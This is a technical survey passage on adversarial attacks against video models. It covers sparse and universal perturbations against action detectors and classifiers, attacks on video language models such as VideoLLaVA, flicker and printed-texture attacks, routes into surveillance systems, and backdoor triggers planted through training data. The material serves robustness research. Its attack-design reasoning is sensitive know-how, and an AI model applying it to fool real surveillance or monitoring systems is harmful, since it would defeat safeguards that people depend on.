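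The attack used the public encoder LanguageBind as its surrogate and the language model VideoLLaVA as its victim. Its success rate was 27.42% on action localization and 79.01% on fine-grained action. Lu and colleagues also tested a second pair of models, with the encoder SigLIP as surrogate and LLaVA-NeXT as victim. The paper gives only percentages, but with 200 questions per task they fit these counts:

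| Victim | Task | Correct before attack | Made wrong | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaVA | Action localization | 62 | 17 | 27.42% |
| VideoLLaVA | Fine-grained action | 81 | 64 | 79.01% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Action localization | 72 | 51 | 70.83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Fine-grained action | 98 | 73 | 74.49% |

For VideoLLaVA, the gap between the tasks is too large to be a sampling accident, but it almost disappears with LLaVA-NeXT. The low figure for localization is therefore specific to one pair of models and does not show that localization generally resists attacks better than recognition does.

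VideoLLaVA's low clean accuracy on localization may explain this. It answered 62 of 200 localization questions correctly, or 31%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest, 31% would correspond to 16 known answers and 46 correct guesses. The same calculation for fine-grained action gives 41 known answers and 40 correct guesses. The attack on localization therefore had few answers to overturn that depended on understanding the video.

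An attack that made a model choose at random among four options would overturn about 75% of its correct answers, and the result for fine-grained action is close to that. In localization, VideoLLaVA kept 45 of its 62 correct answers, although it had done little better than chance on clean video. This looks more like a bias toward certain answers than robustness to the attack. A model that usually answers "at the beginning" will keep doing so when its features change, and some of those answers will be correct.

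A model can gain points on this task by guessing when events usually happen. The localization questions come from Charades-STA, a version of Charades with text queries, and *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its events cluster near the start or end of the videos. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) introduced TVBench, a benchmark whose correct answers are spread evenly over the options. VideoLLaVA scored 23.1% on TVBench's action localization task, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

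The question format also hides errors. In a 30-second video, an attack could move an event by several seconds and the correct answer would still be "at the beginning". The distinction between pouring and watering is finer, so a smaller change in the features may flip the answer. The fine-grained action questions also hardly test time. Cores and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 49% of them correctly from a single random frame and 51% from the video.

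A fairer test would use a model that can locate events in clean video and would ask it for times in seconds. On TVBench's localization task, LLaVA-Video 72B scored 65.6% and Tarsier-34B scored 58.1%. Tarsier-34B fell to 21.9% when Cores and colleagues reversed the videos, so its answers depend on the order of events. An attack study on such a model could report how far the predicted start and end times moved and compare that with the effect on questions about what happened.

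### Attacks from 2026

Attacks on video language models published in 2026 have had aims other than changing the times of events in the models' answers. In *VidDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used white-box access to the models to train a small patch that, when it appears in a video, delays a model's answer by making it extremely long. On driving videos, the average answer from LLaVA-NeXT-Video grew from 28.4 to 333.5 tokens (words or parts of words), and the time to produce it rose from 1.12 to 9.38 seconds.

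*VideoSTF* (2026) reports attacks that only require querying the model. The attacker reverses the video or alters its timing in other ways, up to 30 times, until the model starts repeating itself. The highest success rate was 98%, where success meant that the model repeated itself. Reversing a video also changes when every event in it occurs, so a test of the times the model reports would have to compare them with the new times.

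*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) targets descriptions of driving scenes and measures how far their meaning changes. A description could keep its meaning while a reported time shifted by several seconds, so this measure would not reliably detect an attack on start and end times. No attack paper from 2026 appears to have measured changes in the start and end times that a video language model reports.

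## Damage confined to a few frames

Lu and colleagues' attack on detectors slightly changes every frame of a video. Zeng and colleagues instead heavily corrupted a small part of each action, for example with black or blurred frames, and left the rest clean. Their results show how sensitive detectors are to such damage, but not the worst an attacker could do. An attacker free to change the same frames in any way could do at least as much harm, because they could apply the same corruptions. An attacker who could change each colour value by at most 8 levels could not reproduce a black frame, so the results set no minimum for the harm in that case.

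### Two corrupted test sets

The benchmarks, THUMOS14-C and ActivityNet-v1.3-C, have damage in the middle 1%, 5% or 10% of each action's frames. Each dataset has 15 versions, which combine these three levels with five types of corruption (black frames, motion blur, overexposure, occlusion and packet loss). In the 6.6-second javelin throw, the levels are about 2, 10 and 20 frames. Zeng and colleagues tested seven detectors, all trained on clean video.

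Because snippets overlap, two neighbouring frames contribute to four or five of the roughly 50 feature vectors that cover the throw, so damaging 1% of the frames affects about 9% of the vectors.

In a preliminary test on THUMOS14, a single black frame per action cost every detector at least 1.08 points of mAP. The full results, averaged over all 15 versions at a tIoU threshold of 0.5, show much larger losses:

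| Detector | Encoder | Encoder training | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Loss | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriDet | I3D | frozen | 61.33 | 51.71 | 9.62 | 84.31% |
| ActionFormer | I3D | frozen | 61.53 | 50.61 | 10.92 | 82.25% |
| TriDet | VideoMAEv2 | frozen | 75.16 | 61.10 | 14.06 | 81.29% |
| ActionFormer | VideoMAEv2 | frozen | 73.84 | 58.33 | 15.51 | 78.99% |
| TemporalMaxer | I3D | frozen | 60.72 | 47.82 | 12.90 | 78.76% |
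| AFSD | I3D | end-to-end | 46.05 | 34.47 | 11.58 | 74.85% |
| BasicTAD | SlowOnly | end-to-end | 59.17 | 37.72 | 21.45 | 63.75% |
| E2E-TAD | SlowFast | end-to-end | 56.41 | 30.55 | 25.86 | 54.16% |

These averages hide a large difference between types of damage:

| Detector and encoder | Clean | 1% black | 5% black | 10% black | 10% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E-TAD, SlowFast | 56.41 | 29.23 | 15.54 | 12.22 | 39.30 |
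| ActionFormer, I3D | 61.53 | 54.89 | 44.53 | 29.43 | 46.36 |
| ActionFormer, VideoMAEv2 | 73.84 | 62.83 | 41.19 | 22.34 | 66.30 |
| TriDet, I3D | 61.33 | 55.61 | 46.74 | 33.08 | 47.65 |
| TriDet, VideoMAEv2 | 75.16 | 64.39 | 42.42 | 23.60 | 67.81 |

E2E-TAD lost almost half its score when the middle 1% of each action was blacked out. On clean video, ActionFormer and TriDet score 12 to 14 points higher with VideoMAEv2 than with I3D. The gap grows to about 20 points when a tenth of each action is blurred. But when a tenth of each action is black, they score 7 to 9 points lower with VideoMAEv2 than with I3D.

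Zeng and colleagues also combined two random types of corruption. TriDet with I3D features fell to 43.31 when both types affected the same frames, but only to 50.85 when each affected half of the damaged stretch. Changes in timing also lowered TemporalMaxer's score, from 60.72 to 40.05 when the frame rate changed and to 45.25 with time-lapse. Both scores are below its average of 47.82 for the original five corruptions.

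### TSP features on ActivityNet

Losses on ActivityNet range from 1.77 to 21.48 points. The largest belongs to TriDet with features from TSP, an encoder pretrained on tasks that depend on timing. The table adds the scores for packet loss at the lowest and highest levels:

| Detector and encoder | Clean | 1% packet loss | 10% packet loss | Average, all corruptions | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
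| VSGN, I3D | 31.85 | 31.73 | 30.69 | 30.08 | 94.44% |
| AFSD, I3D (end-to-end) | 32.49 | 32.13 | 30.43 | 29.56 | 90.98% |
| ActionFormer, VideoMAEv2 | 38.47 | 38.46 | 38.08 | 33.93 | 88.19% |
| ActionFormer, TSP | 36.50 | 30.17 | 29.84 | 27.79 | 76.12% |
| TriDet, TSP | 36.66 | 20.58 | 12.82 | 15.18 | 41.41% |

The TSP results look odd. At the 1% level, TriDet scores between 20.58 and 20.70 for four very different types of damage. It scores slightly higher, 22.23, with black frames, even though they do the most harm at higher levels. ActionFormer with TSP features loses more than six points at 1% packet loss, but almost nothing more at 10%.

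A loss that is nearly the same for every type of damage may have another cause. For example, the software that encoded the corrupted videos may have produced slightly different features from those used for the clean scores. Encoding the clean videos again with the same software would show whether this happened. TriDet's score keeps falling as the damage grows, so TriDet is probably sensitive to corruption too, but 41.41% may overstate its sensitivity.

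### Boundaries or labels

Zeng and colleagues used the diagnostic tool DETAD to find out what kind of errors the damage causes. Removing localization errors (right class, poor overlap) improved TriDet's score on THUMOS14 by 5.5% on clean video and 8.1% on corrupted video, while removing wrong labels improved it by only about half a percent on either. ActionFormer on THUMOS14 and TriDet on ActivityNet showed the same pattern.

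The benchmark's design makes this result more likely. At least 90% of each action stays clean, partly because Zeng and colleagues wanted to leave plenty of evidence for its class. The rise of 2.6 percentage points is also small compared with TriDet's loss of at least 9.62 points, so the tool leaves much of the loss unexplained. The finding should not be extended to optimised attacks on the encoder, which lowered mAP too far for slightly shifted boundaries to be the cause.

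### Why the middle matters most

In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues blacked out five consecutive frames at one point in each action, moving that point in steps from 10% to 90% of the way through. ActionFormer's and TemporalMaxer's scores fell most when the black frames were in the middle. Both detectors scored higher than on clean video when the black frames were near the start or end. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the detectors treat the black frames as the boundary of the action, which makes the action easier to locate.

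This explanation could also account for the losses in the middle. Suppose a detector starts or ends an action wherever it finds black frames. Black frames a tenth of the way through the javelin throw would make the detection begin 0.66 seconds late, but its tIoU with the true throw would be 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.5. With black frames exactly halfway, the detector may report the throw as two pieces, each with a tIoU just under 0.5, and both would count as errors. Part of the effect may depend on the threshold, since one of the two pieces would count as correct at 0.3. The detectors' training, which emphasises the centre of each action, may also contribute.

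The middle also seems to matter in trimmed clips, where there are no boundaries to find. In *MATA*, Singh and Chhipa (2026) blacked out one frame at a time in eight-frame gymnastics clips and measured how far the correct class stayed ahead of the next best. Their classifier was most sensitive to losing frames 3 and 4, while the older method D²ST responded more evenly. The test covered only 20 small classification problems, so it is weak evidence.

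A black frame both removes information and inserts an abrupt change. In another test, on diving clips, Singh and Chhipa filled each gap with the previous frame. Accuracy fell only from 80.1% to an average of 74.2% when one, three or five of the eight frames were lost. Repeating frames in the same way on THUMOS14 would help show how much of the damage to detectors comes from the abrupt change.

Zeng and colleagues used the annotations to put the damage in the middle of every action. A real camera fault could fall anywhere, and most THUMOS14 frames are background, so random faults of the same length would probably do less harm than those in the benchmark. An attacker would first have to find the actions by watching the video or running another detector on it.

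### Frozen and end-to-end detectors

The three end-to-end detectors have the lowest relative robustness on THUMOS14-C. Two of them use encoders that none of the frozen detectors use, so the encoder could be the cause. The comparison is fairer among detectors built on I3D, where AFSD, the third end-to-end detector, keeps 74.85% of its score and the frozen detectors keep 78.76% to 84.31%. But AFSD also has a different head and a clean score about 15 points lower. On ActivityNet, AFSD keeps less of its score than VSGN, which also uses I3D, but more than any detector with VideoMAEv2 or TSP features.

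AdaTAD, the only end-to-end detector Lu and colleagues tested, kept more of its clean score under plain I-FGSM than the frozen detectors did. This seems to contradict the pattern above, but the two studies expose detectors to different threats. Training an encoder changes how it responds to pixels, which can weaken a perturbation computed on the public version. It offers no such protection against a black frame, which is not aimed at any particular encoder.

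Training might even make an encoder less tolerant of unusual frames. THUMOS14 has only 200 training videos for detection, far fewer than the collections used for pretraining, and an encoder adapted to them may rely more on actions looking as they did in training. This possible explanation for the result on THUMOS14-C is untested.

AdaTAD also trains only the adapters in an attention-based encoder, while BasicTAD, E2E-TAD and AFSD train convolutional encoders. AdaTAD could therefore react to black frames more like a frozen detector. Running AdaTAD and ActionFormer on THUMOS14-C with the same VideoMAE encoder would test this. A white-box attack through AdaTAD's own encoder would test whether its advantage comes only from the difference between that encoder and the public one. If it does, the attack should remove the advantage.

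### Optimised attacks on one frame

Researchers have computed attacks on a few frames mainly for clip classification. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, made the optimiser favour few frames by penalising

$$\|\delta\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_2$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation of frame $t$ and $\|\delta_t\|_2$ its size, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Two frames with perturbations of size 3 cost 6. Putting the same sum of squares into one frame costs only 4.24, so the penalty pushes the perturbation into fewer frames. The victims were recurrent networks, which pass information from each frame to the next and so carry the damage forward. On the dataset UCF101, changing one frame fooled the classifier on 59.7% of videos.

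Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, attacked convolutional networks instead, using 32-frame clips from Kinetics. They measured how vulnerable each frame position was, then ran I-FGSM on the weakest position alone, with full knowledge of the model. These are the shares of correctly classified clips that became wrong:

| Classifier | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Wei and colleagues' method |
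|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

The weak positions depend on the design of the network. In this version of I3D, the first convolution and the pooling layer after it each halve the number of time steps, so the network samples the clip in steps of four frames. The convolution covers five frames but gives the last one an average weight of 0.10, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the others. As a result, every fourth position from 3 to 31 is much easier to attack than the rest. SlowFast is weak at every fourth frame because only those frames enter both of its branches. ir-CSN does not skip frames in its early layers, and it is vulnerable at every position.

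Viewers could hardly see the attack. Hwang and colleagues showed 15 people pairs of original and altered videos, and the participants reported a difference less often than for pairs of identical videos.

### Choosing frames without the model's gradients

An attacker who can only query the model has to find the important frames by trial and error. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) restricted the search to key frames and, in a second version, to important regions within them. Against the classifier C3D on UCF101, attacking every frame needed about 18,000 queries, the key-frame version 16,300, and the version that also selected regions 12,900. But restricting the search does not always reduce the number of queries. Against another classifier, LRCN, the key-frame version needed 14,700, compared with 12,400 for attacking every frame.

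*TenAd* (2025) points out a weakness in this method, which ranks frames one at a time and never compares whole sets. Two neighbouring frames may each score highly but do much the same damage. Later attacks train a program to select the frames. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025), AstFocus chooses key frames and key regions at the same time.

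*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) trains one program to pick frames and another to pick patches within them. The frame picker is rewarded for choosing a small, representative set and for lowering the classifier's confidence. Once the classifier makes a mistake, the attack removes unnecessary distortion. One version fooled the TSM classifier on 94% of UCF101 videos, with 306 queries on average. AstFocus reached 96% with 1,138 queries, and the 2019 heuristic attack reached 40% with 10,657. The reported perturbation sizes are less reliable, because the paper lists identical values for TSM and C3D on a second dataset.

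Work from 2026 has continued to select frames, but for other tasks. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* compares the frames of a driving video with candidate captions and perturbs the frames that match best. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) collects 14 attacks on clip classifiers, none designed to perturb only a few frames. Across 19 classifiers, average attack success ranged from 49.50% to 76.92%. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that how a network combines evidence across frames matters more than its general type. Attacks on single frames would test that idea directly.

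### Reaching a whole action in a detector

No published attack appears to have optimised changes to just a few frames against a temporal action detector. Altering one frame can change the label of a 32-frame clip, but it directly changes only four of the 50 or so feature vectors that cover the javelin throw. The remaining vectors could still support a detection, so hiding the throw would probably require altering more frames.

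An attacker who knows where the snippets start could affect every vector by altering one frame in 16, which is about 13 frames for the throw or 1,125 for the whole ten-minute video. If the encoder has the same weak positions as the I3D that Hwang and colleagues tested, the spacing of the snippets helps the attacker by putting some frames at weak positions in all four snippets that contain them. Frame 7,650 is one of these, as the 15th, 11th, 7th and 3rd frame of its snippets. The next frame is the 16th, 12th, 8th and 4th, none of which is a weak position.

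A detector's I3D may skip frames differently, so the attacker would have to measure its weak positions again. For clip classifiers, Hwang and colleagues found the weakest position by adding random noise to single frames in only 100 clips.

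## Perturbing a continuous stream without knowing how it will be cut

An attacker who wants to alter only the weak positions must know where each snippet begins. In a stored file, the first snippet normally starts at the first frame, and a detector's published settings give the spacing. A live system cuts a continuous stream into windows, and the attacker does not know where the first one started. The attacker also cannot see future frames, so the method of Lu and colleagues does not fit this setting, because it computes a new perturbation for each finished video. The published work on these two problems covers clip classifiers and other related tasks, but not temporal action detection.

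### A pattern that arrives five frames late

Suppose a classifier reads 16 frames at a time, and an attacker repeatedly adds a 16-frame pattern to the stream. If the pattern starts with the window, each frame gets the part computed for its position. If it starts five frames late, the window still contains all 16 parts, but each is on the wrong frame. The first five frames get parts 12 to 16 of the previous copy, and the other eleven get parts 1 to 11 of the next.

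Not knowing how the stream will be cut matters because the best perturbation for a frame depends on the frame's position in the window. In *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2019), Li, Neupane and colleagues computed perturbations for 16 staggered versions of each clip and compared what the same frame received in each. For a frame that was fifth in one version and ninth in another, the two perturbations had an average correlation of 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern. In one clip of a person applying lipstick, a pattern made for a single alignment worked at offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 15 frames (15 is equivalent to one frame in the other direction) and failed at the other twelve.

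Knowing the start does not solve the problem if the windows overlap. With a new window every four frames, a repeating 16-frame pattern lines up with successive windows at four different offsets, such as 0, 4, 8 and 12, or 1, 5, 9 and 13. Every such set contains exactly one of the four offsets that worked on the lipstick clip, so that pattern would fool the model on one window in four, wherever it started.

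### One pattern for every shift

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes in advance and that works on most videos. Li and colleagues trained one to attack C3D, a classifier that reads 16 frames at a time, using full knowledge of its weights and training data. They trained the pattern on all 16 of its cyclic shifts so that it still works when the classifier's window starts partway through it. The pattern changes no colour value by more than 10 levels.

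The attack was also meant to affect only one chosen action. The attacker does not know when that action will occur and so has to perturb the whole stream, which would normally cause other actions to be misclassified too. Under an ordinary universal perturbation, C3D classified only 45.2% of the other actions correctly, compared with 91.8% accuracy on clean clips. It misclassified archery as swinging, for example, and an operator might soon notice such errors. Training the perturbation to keep all other actions correctly classified as well raised accuracy on those actions to 88.03%.

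The tests used UCF101 and Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures. The first three columns of figures give the share of clips of the chosen action that C3D got wrong, the first two averaged over all 16 offsets:

| Chosen action | Pattern for one alignment | Pattern for all shifts | Same image on every frame | Other actions still correct, same image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF101) | 68.26% | 84% | 87.58% | 83.37% |
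| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.42% | 85.14% | 84.64% | 80.04% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 57.78% | 79.03% | 70.92% | 54.83% |

The paper gives the all-shifts result for lipstick as 84% in one place and 87.52% in another, apparently because this figure was swapped with the one for other actions. With either figure, the pattern trained on all shifts did much better than the one trained on a single alignment.

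Repeating one image on every frame avoids the timing problem, because shifting it in time changes nothing. On UCF101 this worked about as well as a changing pattern, probably because C3D can recognise many of those actions from appearance alone. It did worse on the shaking gesture, where motion matters more, and it was no longer selective. C3D got only 54.83% of the other gestures right, compared with 89.9% on clean clips. Li and colleagues suggest that the shaking gesture is harder to attack because no other gesture in the dataset moves like it. If so, the javelin throw might be easier to hide selectively, since it shares its run-up with the long jump and the pole vault.

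### Changing the colour of whole frames

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes an attack that shifts the red, green and blue values of each frame, applying one shift per colour to every pixel, so the video seems to flicker. A 90-frame clip needs only 270 numbers, compared with about 600,000 colour values for a full perturbation of C3D's input. The attack targeted I3D, using colour frames from Kinetics-400, and again required full access to the model.

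A universal flicker made I3D misclassify 93.0% of the test videos it had classified correctly. A version trained to tolerate any temporal shift reached 83.1%. The first flicker changed colour values by an average of 15.5% of their range, or about 40 of 255 levels, and the second by 18.0%, or about 46. Both changes are much larger than the 8 levels, or 3.1% of the range, that Lu and colleagues' attack allows.

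Even without optimisation, flicker causes much of the damage when the maximum change is 20% of the range. Random jumps between the same two extreme values fooled I3D on 48.0% of videos, compared with 93.0% for the optimised flicker. With a maximum of 5%, the figures fell to 12.2% and 26.2%. Optimisation roughly doubled the fooling rate in both cases, but at 5%, where people might overlook the flicker, even the optimised version was a weak universal attack.

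Pony and colleagues also tested the attack through a real camera by varying the light in a room. I3D classified the latest 90 frames twice a second. At 25 frames a second, each window covered 3.6 seconds, so each frame appeared in about seven windows. In one example, the predicted label changed from ironing to drawing after a delay, because the window still contained clean frames when the attack began. The correct label also took time to return after the attack stopped. The paper gives examples of the live attack but no success rate. The universal version was visible to people in the room, while a version prepared for a known scene needed only a small change in the light.

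### A reusable pattern from still images

Both of these attacks require the victim's weights. Kim and colleagues instead computed their 32-frame pattern on ResNet-101, a still-image classifier, and tested it on six video classifiers with a budget of 16/255. The average attack success rate was 79.31% on Kinetics-400 and 51.96% on UCF101.

These rates appear to count every wrong answer, including those the classifiers gave before the attack. Average clean accuracy was 71.4% on Kinetics-400 and 90.4% on UCF101. If the attack did not turn any wrong answers into correct ones, it overturned about 71% of the correct answers on Kinetics-400 and 47% on UCF101.

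The pattern tolerates shifts because its training does not depend on where a window starts. Each part is trained to push an image's features away from their clean values and to make them differ from the features under the neighbouring parts. Wherever a window starts, its neighbouring frames therefore no longer have similar features. Attack success on UCF101 stayed steady when Kim and colleagues shifted the pattern by 1 to 8 frames. For the 64-frame clips of Kinetics-400, they played the 32-frame pattern twice.

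Universal patterns computed on a video classifier can fit that classifier too closely to work well on others. One made on SlowFast-101 fooled that network on 98.93% of UCF101 videos but fooled TPN-101 on only 8.62%, slightly above TPN-101's 6.4% error rate on clean video. The pattern from still images fooled TPN-101 on 47.67%.

### Work from 2026

A live attack may also start after the system has seen clean video. Shen and colleagues tested this in video object segmentation, where the model remembers its target's appearance in earlier frames. Their attack adds the same image to every frame, so it doesn't need to be aligned with particular frames. When it started at frame 20, tracking collapsed on 88.1% of the remaining valid frames, compared with 89.2% when it started at the first frame. The UAP-SAM2 attack reached only 43.6% from frame 20. Clean memories therefore did little to protect this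 model, although the attacker had full access to it.

With a printed texture, the difficulty is spatial rather than temporal. The texture stays the same from frame to frame, but its size, angle and visibility in the picture change as the camera or the object moves. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) optimised a single texture to work on new videos and along new camera paths. Their method, TARA, requires full access to the victim model.

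They tested it on three tasks. In anticipation, the model predicts the next action in first-person kitchen videos from EPIC-KITCHENS-100. In recognition, it names the action in short clips of people handling objects from Something-Something V2. In future frame generation, also on Something-Something V2, the model DiLA produces the coming frames, and TARA nearly tripled its mean squared error on held-out clips. The victims in the first two tasks included V-JEPA 2, an encoder that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. For those two tasks, these are the shares of correct predictions that became wrong on held-out clips, with each texture inserted digitally along a recorded path:

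| Task | Model | Plain black texture | Kim and colleagues' method | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | V-JEPA 2 | 3.3% | 10.4% | 26.1% |
| Anticipation | V-JEPA 2.1 | 5.0% | 13.6% | 67.1% |
| Anticipation | AVT | 5.0% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Recognition | V-JEPA 2 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 34.7% |
| Recognition | VideoMAE | 10.8% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Recognition | InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 15.7% | 25.7% |

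TARA averaged 41.1% on anticipation and 26.0% on recognition. A texture optimised for one fixed place in the picture averaged 6.6% on anticipation, so ignoring the camera's movement weakened the attack even more here than ignoring alignment did for C3D.

VideoMAE, the encoder family in several of the detectors above, was the least affected. A plain black texture alone overturned 10.8% of its correct answers, and the optimised texture added only about seven percentage points. Kim and colleagues' method also did far less harm here than in its original tests, but it was limited to a small area instead of the whole frame, so the drop does not show that the newer encoders are more robust.

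Xia and colleagues then filmed printed textures on real objects. Against V-JEPA 2, TARA succeeded on 32.1% of anticipation clips and 28.2% of recognition clips, compared with 32.4% and 25.8% for textures inserted digitally into videos from the same collection, so printing and filming did little to weaken the attack on this encoder. They report no tests of printed textures against VideoMAE or InternVideo2.

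### From windows to a list of actions

These success rates all count one prediction per clip, but a system that processes a stream has to combine many predictions. Li and colleagues describe a live classifier that produces a curve of scores for each action, smooths the curves and then uses them to identify which actions are taking place. They ran their attack on separate clips, so their results do not show how it affects the smoothed curves.

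The effect depends on how the system merges its windows. Suppose four overlapping windows each give a real javelin throw a score of 0.9, or 0.1 if the attack fools them. In a stretch of background the scores are the other way round, 0.1 normally and 0.9 if the attack succeeds. The system reports a throw when the merged score is above 0.5:

| Aim | Fooled windows | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
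| Hide a throw | 1 of 4 | 0.70, reported | 0.90, reported |
| Hide a throw | 3 of 4 | 0.30, missed | 0.90, reported |
| Invent a throw | 1 of 4 | 0.30, no report | 0.90, false alarm |
| Invent a throw | 3 of 4 | 0.70, false alarm | 0.90, false alarm |

Averaging scores across windows lets the clean windows outweigh a single fooled one. Taking the highest score makes an action hard to hide but easy to fake, because fooling one window is enough to create a false detection. A temporal action detector does both to some extent. Its neck mixes neighbouring feature vectors, which resembles averaging, and non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring candidate. A pattern tuned to one alignment, which fools one window in four, would therefore be better suited to causing false alarms than to hiding actions.

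An attack's effect also depends on whether it fools neighbouring snippets together. About 50 snippets cover the javelin throw at 252 seconds. If the attack fooled each one independently with a probability of 84%, it would fool all 50 for only about one throw in 6,000. A detector that used the highest score would then almost always find the throw, but one that averaged the scores would almost always miss it, because about 42 of the 50 would be wrong. Neighbouring snippets share 12 of their 16 frames, though, so their failures are probably linked. If the attack always fooled either all 50 or none, it would hide 84% of throws under either rule. The success rate on separate clips is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict how many actions a detector would miss.

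The length of the pattern also has to be chosen. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) studies perturbations that stop generative models from imitating a person's videos. It optimises a pattern on windows long enough to cover most of the frames that influence one encoder output, then repeats the pattern along the rest of the video. For a detector with 16-frame snippets, a 16-frame pattern would meet that condition at the encoder. However, the neck then combines features over several seconds or more, which optimising on single snippets ignores.

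An attack on a stream could also cause timing errors. The delay in the live flickering test suggests that an attack starting halfway through a throw would take effect gradually, as altered frames filled the windows. A detector might then still detect the throw but mark its end too early. With 16-frame snippets at 30 frames a second, the encoder would add about half a second of delay, much less than the 3.6 seconds in the camera test.

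No published experiment appears to have tested a shift-tolerant pattern on a temporal action detector or measured how much of its effect remains after merging. A first test could retrain Li and colleagues' two kinds of pattern for the detector's encoder, add them to THUMOS14 at each of the 16 offsets, and separately count missed actions, false detections and detections shifted in time.

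## What an attacker could reach in surveillance and sport

The attacks described so far ran on research models. To do harm outside the laboratory, an attacker would need access to a system that people rely on and a reason to attack it. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) is an unusually detailed official evaluation of a French trial of one such system, software that monitors security cameras for events such as intrusions and crowd surges. It covers the network links, the error counts and the staff who handled the alerts. The errors occurred in normal use, without an attacker, but they give an idea of what an attack could disrupt.

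### Points of access

An attacker could interfere at six points, from the scene in front of the camera to the data that trained the model:

| Point of access | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker knew in published tests | What the tests attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed scene | Put an object or a light in view | The victim's weights | Models that classify or anticipate actions |
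| Camera and network link | Change frames on their way to the server | The victim's weights, or only a public image classifier | Clip classifiers |
| Uploaded file | Change the file before the system reads it | A public encoder | Temporal action detectors |
| Stored features | Overwrite saved feature vectors | The whole model and the likely queries | A moment retrieval model |
| Downloaded weights | Supply the victim's model | The whole training process | Clip classifiers |
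| Training data | Add mislabelled videos | The list of classes | Clip classifiers |

Anyone who can stand in front of a camera has access to the scene, but the published attacks also require detailed knowledge of the victim model. The flickering light and the printed textures described in the previous section both required its weights.

The tests in the second row added their patterns to stored clips without breaking into a real link. In the French trial, the Paris police sent some images over the 4G mobile network or by radio, and others over optical fibre. An encrypted connection protected any video that crossed a public network, and an attacker who can't decrypt a stream can't add a computed perturbation to it. The attacker would have to take over the camera or the server. With that much control, they could also cut or replace the feed, so a perturbation would be worth the effort only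 if the picture had to look normal to the people watching.

Links also fail without an attacker. The Comité d'évaluation found that some 4G connections could not carry enough frames per second for the software to work properly. This failure is closer to the corruptions that Zeng and colleagues studied than to an adversarial perturbation.

The evidence is strongest for attacks through uploaded files. The uploader can change every frame and take as long as necessary, and Lu and colleagues showed that a public encoder is enough to compute a damaging change. Live camera networks take no uploads, so this threat applies mainly to services that accept video from the public.

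If a system saves features for later use, an attacker who could overwrite them would not be bound by a pixel budget, and the video itself would look untouched. SNEAK, the attack on moment retrieval, computed changes to features only as a step towards altering the pixels. An attacker would have found little to overwrite at SNCF, the French national railway, because the system deleted the analysed streams as soon as it had checked them for an event.

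### Backdoors in weights and training data

An attacker who can change a model's weights or training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular trigger appears in a video. The model behaves normally on all other videos, so a test on clean data does not reveal the backdoor.

In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker controls the training. In their scenario, a user with little computing power downloads a trained model, or pays somebody to train one, and accepts it if it does well on the user's own test videos. The attacker adds a trigger to 10% of the training clips, labels those clips as one target class, and trains the model on the poisoned and clean clips together.

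They adapted five triggers from attacks on still images and tested them on the classifier I3D. These are the results on HMDB51, a dataset of short action clips. Attack success is the share of clips from other classes that the model assigned to the target class once the trigger was present:

| Trigger | What it does to a frame | Accuracy on clean clips | Attack success, same trigger in every frame | Attack success, trigger varies by frame |
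|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.59% | – | – |
| BadNet | Adds a small patch | 69.35% | 98.89% | 99.54% |
| Blend | Mixes in a faint second image | 68.37% | 86.73% | 95.95% |
| SIG | Adds a wave pattern | 68.50% | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| WaNet | Warps the picture slightly | 68.95% | 99.61% | 99.80% |
| FTrojan | Changes a few spatial frequencies | 68.10% | 97.52% | 98.69% |

The clean accuracies, which are for models trained with the same trigger in every frame, are all within 1.5 points of the unattacked model's, so a user who checked only accuracy would probably accept any of these models. Hammoud and colleagues write that varying the trigger from frame to frame almost always improves both attack success and clean accuracy. Their tables support this for attack success, which rose in 11 of 15 comparisons across three datasets, but clean accuracy rose in only five.

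Some proposed backdoor triggers look like ordinary video faults, such as lag, motion blur and compression glitches, so an operator would have no reason to find them suspicious. But these faults also occur by themselves, and a real one might set off the backdoor at the wrong time for the attacker.

*Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumed an attacker with less control. This attacker knows the list of classes and can add mislabelled videos to the training set, but does not run the training or know the model's design.

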